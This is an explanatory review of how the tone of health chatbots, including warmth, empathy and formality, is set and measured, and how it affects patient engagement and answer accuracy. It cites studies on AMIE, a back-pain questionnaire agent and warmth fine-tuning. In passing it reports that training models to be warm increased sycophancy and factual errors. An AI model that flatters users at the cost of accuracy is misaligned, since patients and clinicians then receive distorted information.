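# Personality calibration of conversational AI agents in health settings: how tone affects patient engagement and data accuracy

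## What is a health agent's personality, and how could it affect a patient's answers?

A conversational agent is software that talks with people in text or speech. Text agents are usually called chatbots. Clinics and health companies use conversational agents to take medical histories before appointments, check on patients after treatment, and give standard questionnaires, including patient-reported outcome measures, in which patients rate their own symptoms or functioning. An agent's tone is how it words its questions, as distinct from what it asks. Its personality is the consistent pattern of tone and behaviour from which users infer a character. Calibrating that personality means choosing how much of a trait, such as empathy, suits the task and the patients, then testing whether the agent shows it to that degree.

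An agent's tone could affect engagement, meaning whether patients start, answer, finish and come back. It could also affect data accuracy, meaning how closely the recorded answer matches the patient's true state or behaviour. Engagement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a patient can enjoy a chat and finish it but still leave a wrong answer in the record.

### A chatbot takes histories in Boston

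*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested such an agent with real patients. Between April and November 2025, adults with an urgent care appointment at a Boston primary care practice had a text chat with AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), Google's medical chatbot, up to five days before the visit. AMIE ran on Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 models without extra medical training. The researchers used prompts (written instructions to the model) to take it through five phases. It first established rapport and asked for the main complaint, then asked follow-up questions based on the patient's earlier answers. Next, it summarised the patient's account and invited corrections. It then offered possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, and finally took the patient's questions. The doctor received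 the transcript and a summary. Schaekermann (2026), in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, announced the journal publication in October.

Of 114 patients who started a chat with AMIE, 100 finished it, and the analysis covers the 98 who then saw their doctor. In interviews with 20 patients, people often described AMIE as empathetic and human-like, and some contrasted it with the pressure they felt in a clinic. Most survey respondents would have been happy to use it again, but fewer than half agreed that it would keep their information confidential, or that it was honest and trustworthy. Most of the rest were neutral, and fewer than a tenth disagreed. Physicians who read the transcripts gave AMIE the top band for empathy in 92 of 98 conversations, while the patients rated its empathy lower than the physicians did.

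The study can't show whether the agent's manner caused its good reception, because the researchers never compared different tones of AMIE. They switched its underlying model from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 chats, but they did so to cut delays, and Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, acknowledge that the study had no controlled comparison. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study. Nobody checked whether the patients' answers were true, but AMIE's list of possible diagnoses contained the final diagnosis, taken from the patient's chart eight weeks later, in 88 of 98 cases. So patients presumably told it enough about the complaint that brought them in. That is weak evidence about the accuracy of other answers, such as weekly drinking, which a patient with a sore knee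 could understate by half without affecting the diagnosis.

### Warmth, empathy and formality

Words like "friendly" and "human" combine several traits that a developer can set separately. Warmth is how much an agent's words lead people to infer friendliness and good intent. Expressed empathy is wording that recognises and responds to a patient's feelings, whether or not the system feels anything. Formality is how closely the wording follows standard, impersonal written style rather than everyday speech.

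Suppose a patient has just typed that bad nights are wearing her down, and the next item on the intake list is alcohol. The agent could ask about it in any of these ways:

- Formal, with no warmth or empathy added: "Please state how many alcoholic drinks you had in the past seven days."
- Casual and warm: "Thanks, you're doing great! So, how many alcoholic drinks did you have in the past seven days?"
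- Formal and empathic: "I am sorry that poor sleep is wearing you down. Please state how many alcoholic drinks you had in the past seven days."

All the versions ask for the same number over the same days. The casual version is friendly in a generic way and doesn't address what this patient wrote. The empathic version responds to what she wrote but keeps a formal tone.

In practice, it is very easy to change a question's content while changing its tone. "Had a few drinks this week?" is less formal than the original question, but it also replaces the past seven days with a calendar week and suggests an answer, "a few". Comparing it with the formal version would therefore mean comparing different questions as well as different tones.

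In French and German, a chatbot's formality can be changed largely separately from the rest of its wording, because both languages have an informal and a formal word for "you". In *The Terms of “You(s)”*, Ollier, Nißen and von Wangenheim (2022) took a chatbot prototype from a Swiss health insurer and changed only that pronoun, using "tu" or "vous" in French and "du" or "Sie" in German. Modern English doesn't have this distinction, so developers writing in English have to change formality through vocabulary, contractions and sentence structure, all of which can also affect how hard a question is to read.

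### Why patients respond to tone at all

People carry their social habits over to machines, a finding researchers call "computers are social actors". Schuetzler, Giboney and colleagues (2018), in *The influence of conversational agent embodiment and conversational relevance*, list examples from earlier work of users applying politeness norms to computers, answering a machine's disclosures about itself with their own, and expressing a feeling of connection. People can do this without mistaking the software for a person. AMIE's patients had agreed in writing to chat with an AI, and they still called it human-like.

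Such an agent evokes what is usually called social presence, the sense of dealing with another social being. Relevant replies increase it, a richer medium tends to, and a face on the screen may. In an example from Schuetzler and colleagues, an agent asks for a favourite film and the user names *Saving Private Ryan*. An agent that replies with a remark about war films seems to have understood, whereas one that calls every film "nice" seems absent. In 2018 designers had to build in that relevance, but a language model now provides it by default. AMIE, for example, based its questions on what the patient had already written. Even an agent with deliberately flat wording may therefore have considerable social presence.

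Researchers measure social presence by asking users about it. In the questionnaire that Ollier and colleagues used, users rate five statements about the chatbot, Mia, from 1 to 7, including "I felt a sense of human warmth in Mia". If a developer makes the chatbot's wording warmer and the presence score rises, part of the rise may only reflect that users noticed the warmth.

Presence could make patients more or less honest. According to Schuetzler and colleagues, it can build trust, which makes people more comfortable revealing things. It can also make them think about the impression they are giving, which leads to socially desirable responding, or adjusting answers towards what they think others will approve of. The researchers point out that confessional booths and the psychoanalyst's couch both hide the listener's face. They predicted that in an interview on sensitive matters, the worry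 about impressions would have the stronger effect.

### From the true state to the stored record

An accurate answer depends on more than honesty. For a record to correctly show that a patient had 14 alcoholic drinks in the past seven days, she must take part, understand the question, make the effort to recall, and decide to be candid. The agent must then record what she meant. Tone could plausibly affect each of these steps, and a tone that helps at one may do harm at another.

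An agent's tone could first affect whether patients take part, and nothing later can repair a missing answer. A friendly opening might persuade a hesitant patient to continue, while chattiness might strike another as childish or make the conversation too long. Completion rates reveal little about these effects, as the Boston study shows. The practice scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and 140 eligible patients agreed by phone to take part. Most of the others were out of the study before AMIE had written anything, so its tone could not have influenced them. Brodeur and colleagues attribute the 14 unfinished chats to protocol deviations or patients' technical trouble (seven), system failures (five) and exclusion criteria (two). They list nobody who left because of the way AMIE talked. However, these patients were paid $25, later $50, and a physician was on the video call,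 which may have kept some from leaving. A patient alone with a phone can simply close the window. Tone could also bias the data if it drives away some kinds of patients more than others. If heavy drinkers leave, the average reported drinking will be too low even if every remaining answer is true.

A patient who stays in the conversation has to understand what the agent is asking. She may not know, for example, whether a large glass of strong wine counts as one drink. Everyday words help, and the patients in the Boston interviews praised AMIE's plain language. Plain language differs from casual language, which tends to be vaguer, and from formal language, which tends to use harder words. Empathy can also cause misunderstanding. If the agent sympathizes about her bad nights before asking about alcohol, the patient may think it is asking only about drinking to fall asleep and leave out the wine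 she had with dinner.

Then she has to work out the number by going back through the week day by day. Many people will not bother. Survey researchers use the word satisficing for giving an answer that is good enough to move on, such as "about ten", instead of working out the right one. Warmth might make her willing to take more trouble for the agent's sake. She might also take formal wording as a sign that the exact figure matters, and breezy wording as a sign that a guess will do. Sympathetic prefaces also take time to read, and by the twentieth question she may have little patience left for arithmetic.

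Even if she does arrive at fourteen, she can still type "six". A warm agent may seem less likely to judge her, or it may seem more like somebody whose good opinion is worth keeping, and the same person could easily have both reactions. The Boston study is a poor guide to what patients would confide to a chatbot in private, because a physician followed each conversation by screen-sharing and the patients knew it. Brodeur and colleagues concede that this may have affected both behaviour and ratings. Still, in the two chats that ended on exclusion criteria, one involving pregnancy and the other mental health, the reason for the visit in the chart did not match what the patient wanted to discuss. Those patients may have told the chatbot something they had kept from the clinic's staff, or whoever booked the visit may have written down something convenient, and the study gives no way to tell which.

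In the last step, the agent interprets and records the answer. Patients in conversation rarely give an exact number. They write things like "a couple most nights, more on Saturday", and the agent has to ask again or make something up. A strongly reassuring agent might accept the vague answer or record it as "light social drinking". Physicians who supervised AMIE raised a related but hypothetical risk, that it might over-validate a patient's health anxiety. AMIE also made a plain mistake when it told one patient that a past operation was still to come, and the supervising physician corrected it. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, reporting on the Lancet version, reports one conversation with a hallucination (a statement the model made up) and five to which clinical information was added.

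AMIE's summary invites the patient to correct it. This is a sensible guard against such errors, but it works only if the patient points them out. If people really are polite to computers, some will let a small error stand rather than contradict an agent that has used a kind tone with them for twenty minutes.

### More disclosure and more accuracy

Self-disclosure, the deliberate revealing of information about oneself, is fairly easy to count. A researcher can tally words, topics, or the number of drinks a patient admits to. A higher count can mean a more accurate answer, but it doesn't always. Suppose the woman with fourteen drinks tells a formal agent "six" and a warm one "ten". She has disclosed more to the warm agent, and the error has shrunk from eight drinks to four. But she might instead write the warm agent three paragraphs about her sleep and her job and still say "six". She would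 then have disclosed much more without making her answer about alcohol any more accurate.

Disclosure can also go up while accuracy goes down. Schuetzler and colleagues describe underage drinkers, who tend to overestimate how much their peers drink. They may exaggerate their own drinking to impress a peer, or hide it from a parent or teacher to avoid punishment. An agent's tone could have similar effects. If a student who had four drinks told a chummy, slangy chatbot "eight" and a formal one "two", the chummy chatbot would record four times as much drinking as the formal one, but its record would be off by four drinks instead of two.

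In the transcripts, the student's case looks the same as the first one, with the friendlier agent getting the higher number. That number could be closer to the truth or further from it, depending on whether the respondent was inclined to understate or overstate. Finding out requires evidence from outside the conversation, such as a medical record or a biological test for alcohol.

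## How do developers set an agent's tone, and does it stay as set?

Developers of an agent that runs on a language model can set its tone by writing instructions, training the model further on examples of the tone they want, or adding controls that change the tone during a conversation. Whichever method they choose, they have to check the agent's tone with patients, because it can differ from the one they intended.

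### Instructions in a system prompt

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer writes for the model and that patients normally don't see. The software places it ahead of the conversation every time the model writes a reply. The prompt doesn't change the model itself, so a developer can rewrite it in minutes without programming. Its effect depends on how a particular model responds to words like "friendly".

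In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Power Chatbots for Collecting User Self-Reported Data*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023) describe an early attempt to set a chatbot's tone through its prompt, using a 2022 version of GPT-3 that predates ChatGPT. Their chatbots asked about sleep, food, work and exercise. Half of the prompts described the chatbot as someone "who always shows empathy and engages my customer in conversations", and the other half left that phrase out. The prompts also listed the items to collect either as a form with blanks or in ordinary sentences. Of the 48 participants, 12 tried each of the four resulting designs.

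The empathy phrase raised the share of turns expressing sympathy from 1.7% to 4.3% when the prompts were written in ordinary sentences, and from 2.8% to 3.7% when they were written as a form. But participants' ratings of whether the chatbot talked more like an empathetic human or a mechanical robot did not differ significantly between designs. With 12 people per design, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

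The phrase about empathy also affected how much the chatbots collected, and whether they collected more or less seemed to depend on the rest of the prompt. When the prompt was written in ordinary sentences, the chatbots obtained 72% of the items with the phrase and 83% without it. With the phrase, they spent more of their turns acknowledging what people had said and fewer asking the questions they were supposed to ask. When the prompt was written as a form, the phrase seemed to help, if anything (83% with it, 77% without).

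Wei and colleagues let participants make up their stories, so these percentages measure only whether the chatbot got an answer, not whether the answer was true. Some of the chatbot's own replies were plainly wrong. When one participant said they had skipped yesterday's workout, the chatbot answered that skipping is good for heart health and endurance.

### A back-pain agent with empathy "in the right amount"

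Fraile Navarro and Peleg (2026), in *Conversational AI for Automated Patient Questionnaire Completion*, used a much more capable model, GPT-5, for a real clinical questionnaire. Their agent collects the 41 data items that a US National Institutes of Health task force recommends recording for people with chronic low back pain. It raises a topic, such as sleep or daily activities, lets the patient answer several items at once, and then turns the reply into one code per question.

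Without explicit limits on its tone, Fraile Navarro and Peleg's agent tended to be too friendly, enthusiastic or colloquial for a health professional discussing back pain. They also thought it sometimes expressed so much empathy that the empathy could seem forced, particularly to users who knew they were talking to an AI. Their prompt therefore asks for a manner that is "fun but appropriate for your role (no slang and respectable)", with "empathy in the right amount".

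The ban on slang is easy to check in a transcript, but "the right amount" is not, because the prompt doesn't define it. Two models could follow the instruction equally well and sound quite different. A more testable instruction might be to acknowledge any feeling the patient mentions in one short sentence and then ask the next question.

The prompt also instructs the model to converse freely and ask less technical questions than those in the survey. This affects more than tone, because the model may now word a question differently for each patient. Fraile Navarro and Peleg describe an earlier system, Chat-ePRO, whose developers instead instructed the model not to alter the content of the questions.

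After each topic, the agent lists the answers it has recorded and marks each one green for high confidence, amber for partial confidence or red for none. The model produced these traffic-light colours without being instructed to in an early test, and the developers liked them and added them to the prompt. The patient can then confirm or correct the list. But the colours reflect the model's own confidence, so a wrong answer recorded with high confidence will appear in green.

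The pilot produced two examples of what the read-back has to catch. One user swapped herour height and weight figures, and the agent accepted the implausible result, 59 cm and 165 kg, without question. Another user, asked about four aspects of her sleep, said she had some problems falling asleep. The agent recorded "somewhat" for that item and also inferred that she had somewhat of a problem with her sleep in general. Fraile Navarro and Peleg credit the agent with reasoning that completed missing information. In a patient-reported measure this seems more like a fault, because the agent supplied the second answer. People who lie awake for an hour and then sleep soundly might well rate the two items differently.

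Neither error has an obvious connection to tone, and a friendlier or stiffer agent would probably have made both. For the swapped numbers, the developers suggest separate quality-control code, which could reject a height of 59 centimetres without relying on the model.

There is little evidence that patients like the agent's tone. Four people held the 40 pilot conversations. Eight members of a consumer panel, six of them patients, watched a short video of the agent in use. They were positive overall, but two found the agent too wordy and its sentences too long, even though the prompt specifies short dialogues. Fraile Navarro and Peleg never compared one tone with another, so we don't know whether a "fun but appropriate" tone gets more complete or accurate answers than a plain questionnaire tone.

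### The same prompt on a newer model

Fraile Navarro and Peleg wrote the first seven versions of their prompt with GPT-4o and the last two with GPT-5. Prompts that had worked on the older model needed further tuning or stopped working as expected. They also found that, with the same prompt, GPT-4o was "friendly enough" and GPT-5.1 was "too friendly". This is the developers' impression and not a measurement, but a clinic could miss such a change if it never reread transcripts after an update.

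They recommend fixing the agent to one dated release of the model and testing again before moving to another. They also warn that a provider may change a model without telling its users. Fixing the release works only while the provider offers it, though, and OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would withdraw GPT-4o.

Thousands of GPT-4o's users protested, many saying that its successors were cold and had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested that complaint in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. They scripted 14 emotionally difficult conversations of ten turns each and ran every script five times on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. All three models had the same short system prompt, with instructions to be warm, helpful and honest about their limitations. Another language model then scored the replies from 1 to 10. The average empathy scores were 8.73, 8.80 and 8.83, with no significant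 difference.

Two developers found a newer model too friendly, many users found newer models too cold, and an automated judge found no change in empathy. These results don't necessarily conflict, since they concern different GPT-5 models under different prompts, and empathy and friendliness are different traits. Scores this close to the top of the scale also leave little room to show a difference, and an effusive reply and a restrained one might both earn a 9. The judge comes from Keeman and Keeman's own company, which is another reason for someone else to repeat the test.

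Other behaviour did change under the identical prompt. The score for recognising a crisis rose from 8.41 with GPT-4o to 9.20 with GPT-5-mini, while the score for avoiding unsafe advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. In the panic-attack script, the unsafe-advice score fell by about two points. The back-pain agent's prompt forbids treatment advice, so after an update its developers would have to check that the new model still obeys that rule and hasn't become too chummy.

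### Training the tone into the model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples. This changes the model itself, so the tone no longer depends on an instruction at the start of each conversation. It takes more work than writing a prompt, and a developer who moves to a new model has to do it again.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, show how developers can set a model's tone through training. They took real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite each of ChatGPT's replies to sound warmer while keeping its content. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations. The models' warmth scores rose steeply over the first two passes through the examples and then levelled off. Human raters agreed that the trained models sounded warmer than the originals.

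In the earlier preprint of this work, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), GPT-4o rewrote 3,667 replies from 1,617 conversations as if each came from "someone's closest and most supportive friend". It was instructed to offer reassurance, show empathy with the user's situation, and write in a casual style with contractions and the word "we". The training therefore raised warmth, expressed empathy and informality together, and made replies about a sixth shorter on average.

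A clinic might want an agent that is empathic without being casual. One of the warm models, asked for the most likely diagnosis of a quiet woman with a flattened mood, began with "I totally get where you're coming from!" A developer who wants an agent to be both formal and empathic would have to prepare examples that are both. The warm models also made more factual errors, though researchers disagree about how much of the increase was due to the warmth.

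Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, tried both prompting and fine-tuning. They first tested eight system prompts on GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama model, ranging from one that avoided emotional language to one that put emotional connection first. Warm prompts reliably raised the empathy of replies to counselling questions, as scored by another language model. Finer control was harder. One prompt asked for warmth with emotional content, directness with facts, and no unnecessary warmth. The models could apply the last instruction too broadly, making their replies less empathic than intended. The researchers concluded that instructions about tone don't control it reliably enough.

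Their fine-tuning results were uneven too. They trained three models on a larger collection of ChatGPT conversations, in three versions: one with the original replies, one with warm rewrites, and one with rewrites whose tone depended on the subject. The table gives the empathy score on the counselling questions for each.

| Model | Before training | Original replies | Warm rewrites | Tone set by subject |
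|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.47 | 3.25 | 4.28 | 3.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.95 | 3.04 | 4.00 | 3.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.55 | 3.19 | 4.49 | 3.32 |

The warm rewrites raised the Llama and DeepSeek models' scores substantially but barely changed Qwen's, which had started higher. Training on the original replies lowered all three scores, although nobody was trying to make the models colder. A clinic that fine-tunes a model for another purpose, such as teaching it the local forms, could also change the model's tone by accident.

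Setting the tone by subject lowered all three models' scores on this collection. The idea is still appealing for health agents, which may have to ask about a prescription and then respond to a bereavement. Shi and colleagues report better results with a smaller set of examples that they chose to match the tasks. In that set, medical and safety questions got a professional tone and emotional support got a warm one.

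### Controls that change the tone during use

Some developers let users set the tone. The simplest way is to include a sentence about it in the instructions to patients. Fraile Navarro and Peleg told their patients they could ask the agent for a different tone or for fewer questions at a time.

Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, built a chatbot with eight sliders, each running from 1 to 5. Some labels, such as "engagement" and "decency", are clearer than others, such as "profoundness" and "subservience". Sixty people recruited online talked with the chatbot about a stressful deadline, a nightmare and a difficult team project. They set all the sliders at the start and could move one after each reply. The sliders worked through an ordinary prompt. With every message, the software inserted the current settings and a description of what each level meant,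 so the sliders' precision depended on how well the model interpreted those descriptions.

Users disagreed about how well this worked. One said that a change of "a notch or two was not always perceptible", while another clearly noticed shifts in tone. A third found it hard to imagine how all the settings would sound together. Many also changed their minds. In the conversation about the nightmare, 63% belonged to a group whose settings went up and down, for instance by starting a trait high and lowering it after seeing the replies. So the tone a patient asks for beforehand may not be the one they want later in the conversation.

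Participants trusted this chatbot more (3.85 out of 5) than they had said they trusted automated systems in general (3.57). But nobody in the study used a version without sliders, so the difference may come from having enjoyed an hour with GPT-4.1 rather than from being able to adjust it.

A developer can also set the strength of an agent's personality in advance. In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2025) used prompts that combined descriptions of personality traits with style cues to create agents with low, medium or high personality intensity. In a travel-planning study with 150 people, the medium agent got the best ratings for trust, enjoyment and likeability, among other things. However, planning a holiday is very different from reporting symptoms, and these ratings of the agent don't measure the accuracy of what people told it.

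As a next step, Rahman and Desai (2026), in *Behavior-Adaptive Conversational Agents*, propose letting the agent pick a role, such as coach or tutor, and a strength of personality before every turn, according to the task, the user and the urgency. For a medical reminder, it might drop the small talk and become concise and serious. They do not test the proposal in an experiment. They also acknowledge that keeping a model at a middle level of personality over time remains difficult. This is a problem because their travel planners liked that level best.

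Adjustable tone also makes questionnaire answers harder to compare. Suppose a patient sets the agent to brisk in January and gentle in March, and her reported pain goes up. Her pain may have worsened, or she may complain more freely to a gentle agent. The same problem arises when a clinic compares patients who chose different settings. Developers who offer such controls should at least store the setting with each answer, so that someone can later check whether tone affected the answers.

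### Measuring the tone that patients get

The most direct way to find out how an agent sounds is to ask people, but those who talked to it and those who read the transcripts can judge it differently. In the Boston study of AMIE, physicians reading the transcripts rated the chatbot's empathy higher than its patients did. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, researchers coding the transcripts found more sympathy in the chatbots with the empathy phrase, but the people who had talked to them rated them no differently from the others. A researcher who wants to know whether sympathetic wording changes patients' answers therefore needs transcripts to check that the agent used such wording and patients' ratings to check whether they noticed it.

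Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers also compute scores from the text. The warmth score that Ibrahim and colleagues used comes from *HumT DumT* (2025). It relies on GPT-2, an old and small language model that can estimate how likely a given text is to follow a given opening. The software compares how likely the agent's reply is after openings such as "My friend said" or "My mentor said" with how likely it is after "The stranger said" or "The examiner said":

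warmth = log P(reply | warm speaker) − log P(reply | cold speaker)

A positive score means that the reply sounds more like something a friend would say. But friends also talk casually, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that a low score suggests a formal or distant style, so a kind message in formal English could score as cold. Shi and colleagues object that many automatic measures of empathy detect only surface warmth, and they trained their own measure on a wider range of texts.

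Scores like these can also show which traits are correlated. *HumT DumT* found that the more human a language model's output sounded, the more it resembled the speech of someone close (a correlation of 0.87) and the less it resembled that of someone with high status (−0.80). A developer who makes an agent sound more human may therefore also make it sound less authoritative. It is still unclear whether that is good for a medical questionnaire.

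Keeman and Keeman used a second language model as the judge, which is more flexible because the developer can describe in words what to look for. But they cite earlier work in which surface features, especially apologetic language, could reverse such a judge's preference about which reply was safer. This is a serious problem for measuring tone, since an agent's apologies are part of its tone.

Formality is easier to define. Heylighen and Dewaele (1995), in *Measuring formality through word frequencies*, start from the observation that casual speech leans on its context. Words like "it", "you" and "down there" make sense only to somebody who knows the situation, whereas formal writing spells things out with nouns. Their F-score adds up the percentages of some kinds of word and subtracts others:

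F = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) / 2

The result lies between 0 and 100. In Dutch samples, speech scored from about 39 to 44, novels 52.5, scientific texts 65.7 and newspapers 68.1. Here is the calculation for two ways of asking about back pain, each ten words long:

| Sentence | Words that add | Words that subtract | F |
|---|---|---|---|
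| "Report the severity of the pain in the lower back." | 9 (90%) | 1 (10%) | (90 − 10 + 100) / 2 = 90 |
| "How badly does it hurt down in the lower back?" | 4 (40%) | 6 (60%) | (40 − 60 + 100) / 2 = 40 |

In the first sentence, only the verb "report" lowers the score. In the second, the adverbs "how", "badly" and "down", the verbs "does" and "hurt", and the pronoun "it" all lower it. The first sentence scores higher, as expected, but its score of 90 is far above any newspaper's, which shows how unstable the measure is on a single sentence. *Formality Score*, the help page of a program that computes the measure, quotes a warning from Heylighen and Dewaele that a sample probably needs a few hundred words to be even minimally reliable. A developer should therefore pool an agent's messages over many conversations before scoring them.

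Even with enough text, the F-score can mislead in a health setting. The opening "I am sorry that poor sleep is wearing you down" is formal and empathic, but three of its ten words raise the score and six lower it, so it gets 35, less than the casual question about back pain. Addressing a person's feelings is hard without "I", "you" and some verbs, so adding empathy will tend to lower the score even when the style remains formal. The F-score also would not have distinguished "du" from "Sie" in the Swiss insurer's chatbot, because both words are pronouns.

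None of these scores depends on when the agent says something. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?*, Amelung, Bean and colleagues (2026) instead had two experts rate whole conversations, using a scheme made for judging how medical school applicants deal with patients and adapted to text. The experts rated each conversation plus, zero or minus on sensitivity (responding to feelings), structuring (organising the conversation and getting the essential information), non-intrusiveness (respecting and involving the patient) and non-hostility.

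Without knowing which model was involved, the experts rated 12 conversations in which volunteers, acting out a medical scenario, asked GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ what to do. The experts' initial agreement was fairly good on average but lowest for non-hostility, partly because one of them treated a missing reply as a technical fault and the other as hostile behaviour. After settling such differences, they found the models polite, mixed on sensitivity and non-intrusiveness, and poor at structuring.

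The models often expressed sympathy at the wrong times. They might say they were "sorry to hear" about the first complaint but offer no sympathy later, when they mentioned an alarming diagnosis. In one conversation, a model told a user that vomiting twice a week was concerning. When the user asked how urgent it was, the model said it was sorry but couldn't find any relevant information, and it apologized again when the user repeated the question. An automated count of apologies would have rated that conversation as empathetic.

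Twelve conversations with models from 2024 can't establish how today's agents behave, and Amelung and colleagues picked the longest conversations they had for their two scenarios, which may have been the ones that went badly. The volunteers also wanted information, so the low marks for structuring may not apply to an agent that has to ask about 41 items. The method would still suit such an agent well. Experts reading the back-pain conversations could judge whether the agent expressed sympathy when the patient needed it and whether it then returned to its question and got an answer.

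## Do warmth and empathy keep patients engaged?

If a clinic asks patients to report symptoms to a chatbot every week for two months, the patients might like the chatbot, say they intend to use it, finish the conversations they start, or come back the following week. Researchers can count all of these as engagement, but only finishing and returning add answers to the record. Liking and intention are much easier to measure because a questionnaire after one conversation is enough, and much of the research on warm and empathic agents measures only these.

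### Liking a sympathetic chatbot

Liu and Sundar (2018), in *Should Machines Express Sympathy and Empathy?*, tested a chatbot that gave medical information about a sensitive personal issue. First, 158 people read a dialogue between the chatbot and a user. Then another 88, recruited from a university and an online task platform, talked to a working chatbot themselves. One version gave only advice. The others added a particular kind of remark, and Penn State's *Empathetic machines favored by skeptics but might creep out believers* gives examples:

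- Sympathy: "I am sorry to hear that."
- Cognitive empathy, which acknowledges the feeling from the outside: "That issue can be quite disturbing."
- Affective empathy, which claims to understand the feeling: "I understand your anxiety about the situation."

People generally preferred sympathy and empathy to plain advice. Sympathy and affective empathy worked best, but cognitive empathy, which Sundar called "almost antiseptic", did not quite work.

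The preference was strongest among people who doubted that machines could understand feelings. Liu suggests that they took the remarks as courtesies. People who thought machines could have emotions reacted negatively. But most of the sample didn't believe this, and each version had only about 22 users, so the finding about believers must rest on very few people. Beliefs about machines may also have changed since 2018, now that so many people talk to language models.

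A newer experiment found the opposite about both the topic and the kind of empathy. In *Does AI-Driven Empathy Work in Healthcare Marketing?*, Kim, Kim and Chung (2026) found that people viewed a chatbot without empathy most favourably when the illness was stigmatised. For other illnesses, cognitive empathy was more effective. Perhaps a sympathetic remark about a stigmatised illness reminds people that others might pity or judge them. Developers can't assume that sympathy will make patients like a chatbot more.

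In *On the Benefits of Directness in Virtual Characters for Motivational Interviews*, O'Mahony, Ennis and Ross (2024) compared a warm and a direct version of an animated counsellor. The counsellor gave a motivational interview about exercise, using questions to get people to say for themselves what they might change. Twenty-five people each spoke with one version from their own computers, while a hidden researcher triggered each of its lines. The researchers expected people to prefer the warm version, but the direct version got higher average ratings on all eight questionnaire items, including satisfaction, trust and liking. Only the difference on "I have a good relationship with the agent" was significant by itself (3.42 against 2.85 out of 5). On "I would continue talking with the agent", the direct version averaged 3.33 and the warm version 3.08, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

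O'Mahony and colleagues also analysed all the ratings together and found a significant preference for directness (p = 0.034). However, this analysis treated the 200 ratings as independent, although they came from 25 people. Someone who likes the counsellor will probably give high ratings on all eight items, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The researchers used ChatGPT to reword only the beginning and end of the script, and the direct version came out slightly shorter. As they acknowledge, people may have preferred it because it got to the point faster.

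### Warmer, but less genuine

In *Artificial empathy in healthcare chatbots*, Seitz (2024) measured trust and intention to use as well as warmth. In the first experiment, 355 people with an average age of 26 imagined having a chest pain that spread to their arms and got worse when they breathed. Each described it to one of four scripted chatbots, which suggested muscular tension as the most likely cause. The conversations were identical except that three chatbots made three or four empathic remarks. One offered help ("I will give my best to help you"), another expressed sympathy ("I feel sorry for you"), and the third claimed to share or understand the user's feelings ("I can empathize well with your situation now").

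The second experiment repeated this with 345 people and a chatbot that had a name, Jan, and a photograph of a male physician. In the third, 361 people watched a video of a text chat that they believed was between a patient and a human physician. Seitz measured warmth and also authenticity, meaning whether the agent seemed to be itself or to be faking its identity and behaviour to please the user. These are the average scores:

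| Remarks | Plain chatbot: warmth | Plain chatbot: authenticity | "Jan": warmth | "Jan": authenticity | Physician: warmth | Physician: authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.22 | 5.45 | 4.57 | 4.97 | 5.17 | 5.08 |
| Offers of help | 4.78 | 4.90 | 5.03 | 4.82 | 5.54 | 5.02 |
| Sympathy | 4.94 | 4.55 | 4.96 | 4.22 | 5.71 | 4.96 |
| Shared feelings | 4.91 | 4.42 | 5.06 | 4.19 | 5.59 | 5.20 |

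All the empathic remarks made the agents seem warmer. But the chatbots that expressed sympathy or claimed to share feelings also seemed clearly less authentic, and giving the chatbot a human name and face didn't prevent this. The physician seemed no less authentic when making the same remarks.

Despite these differences, neither trust nor intention to use differed significantly between the chatbots in either experiment. Seitz argues that the gain in warmth and the loss of authenticity cancelled each other out. For the plain chatbot that claimed to share feelings, the remarks raised warmth by 0.68 points and lowered authenticity by 1.02. Each extra point of warmth went with 0.36 more trust, each point of authenticity with 0.28 more trust, and each point of trust with 0.87 more intention to use. Multiplying along each path gives its estimated effect on intention:

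through warmth: 0.68 × 0.36 × 0.87 ≈ +0.21

through authenticity: −1.02 × 0.28 × 0.87 ≈ −0.25

These nearly add up to zero, as the explanation requires. But the explanation doesn't easily account for the experiment with the physician, where empathy raised warmth without lowering authenticity. Nothing was there to cancel the benefit, yet trust and intention still didn't rise significantly. Warmth may cause less trust than the calculation assumes. People gave all their ratings in the same questionnaire, and those who liked the agent for some other reason may have rated it higher on everything. Empathy may also have had an effect too small for these experiments to detect, since Seitz chose the sample size to detect a small-to-medium one.

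Offers of help might be safer than claims to share feelings. In the first experiment they reduced authenticity about half as much, and with "Jan" the reduction was too small to be significant. In an earlier experiment by Seitz, with 403 people and five diagnosis chatbots, emotional expressions similarly increased social presence but reduced authenticity, while caring behaviour had the opposite effects. For the patient who sleeps badly, an agent could therefore replace "I am sorry that poor sleep is wearing you down" with "I will note the poor sleep so that your doctor can help with it." This still responds to what she wrote but doesn't claim that software feels sorry.

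### A friendly tone can make risks seem smaller

A conversational tone could also change how much patients think they need the tool. In *Talking health with a machine*, Bellur and Sundar (2016) randomly assigned 172 undergraduates to six versions of a website that asked about their health risks through an instant-messaging window. All versions asked the same questions, but half added short conversational phrases such as "Mm-hmm", "Go on" and "OK, let's talk about exercise" (Penn State, *Interactive health apps may inspire healthy behaviors, but watch the tone*). Students who got these phrases felt less susceptible to obesity, diabetes and heart disease.

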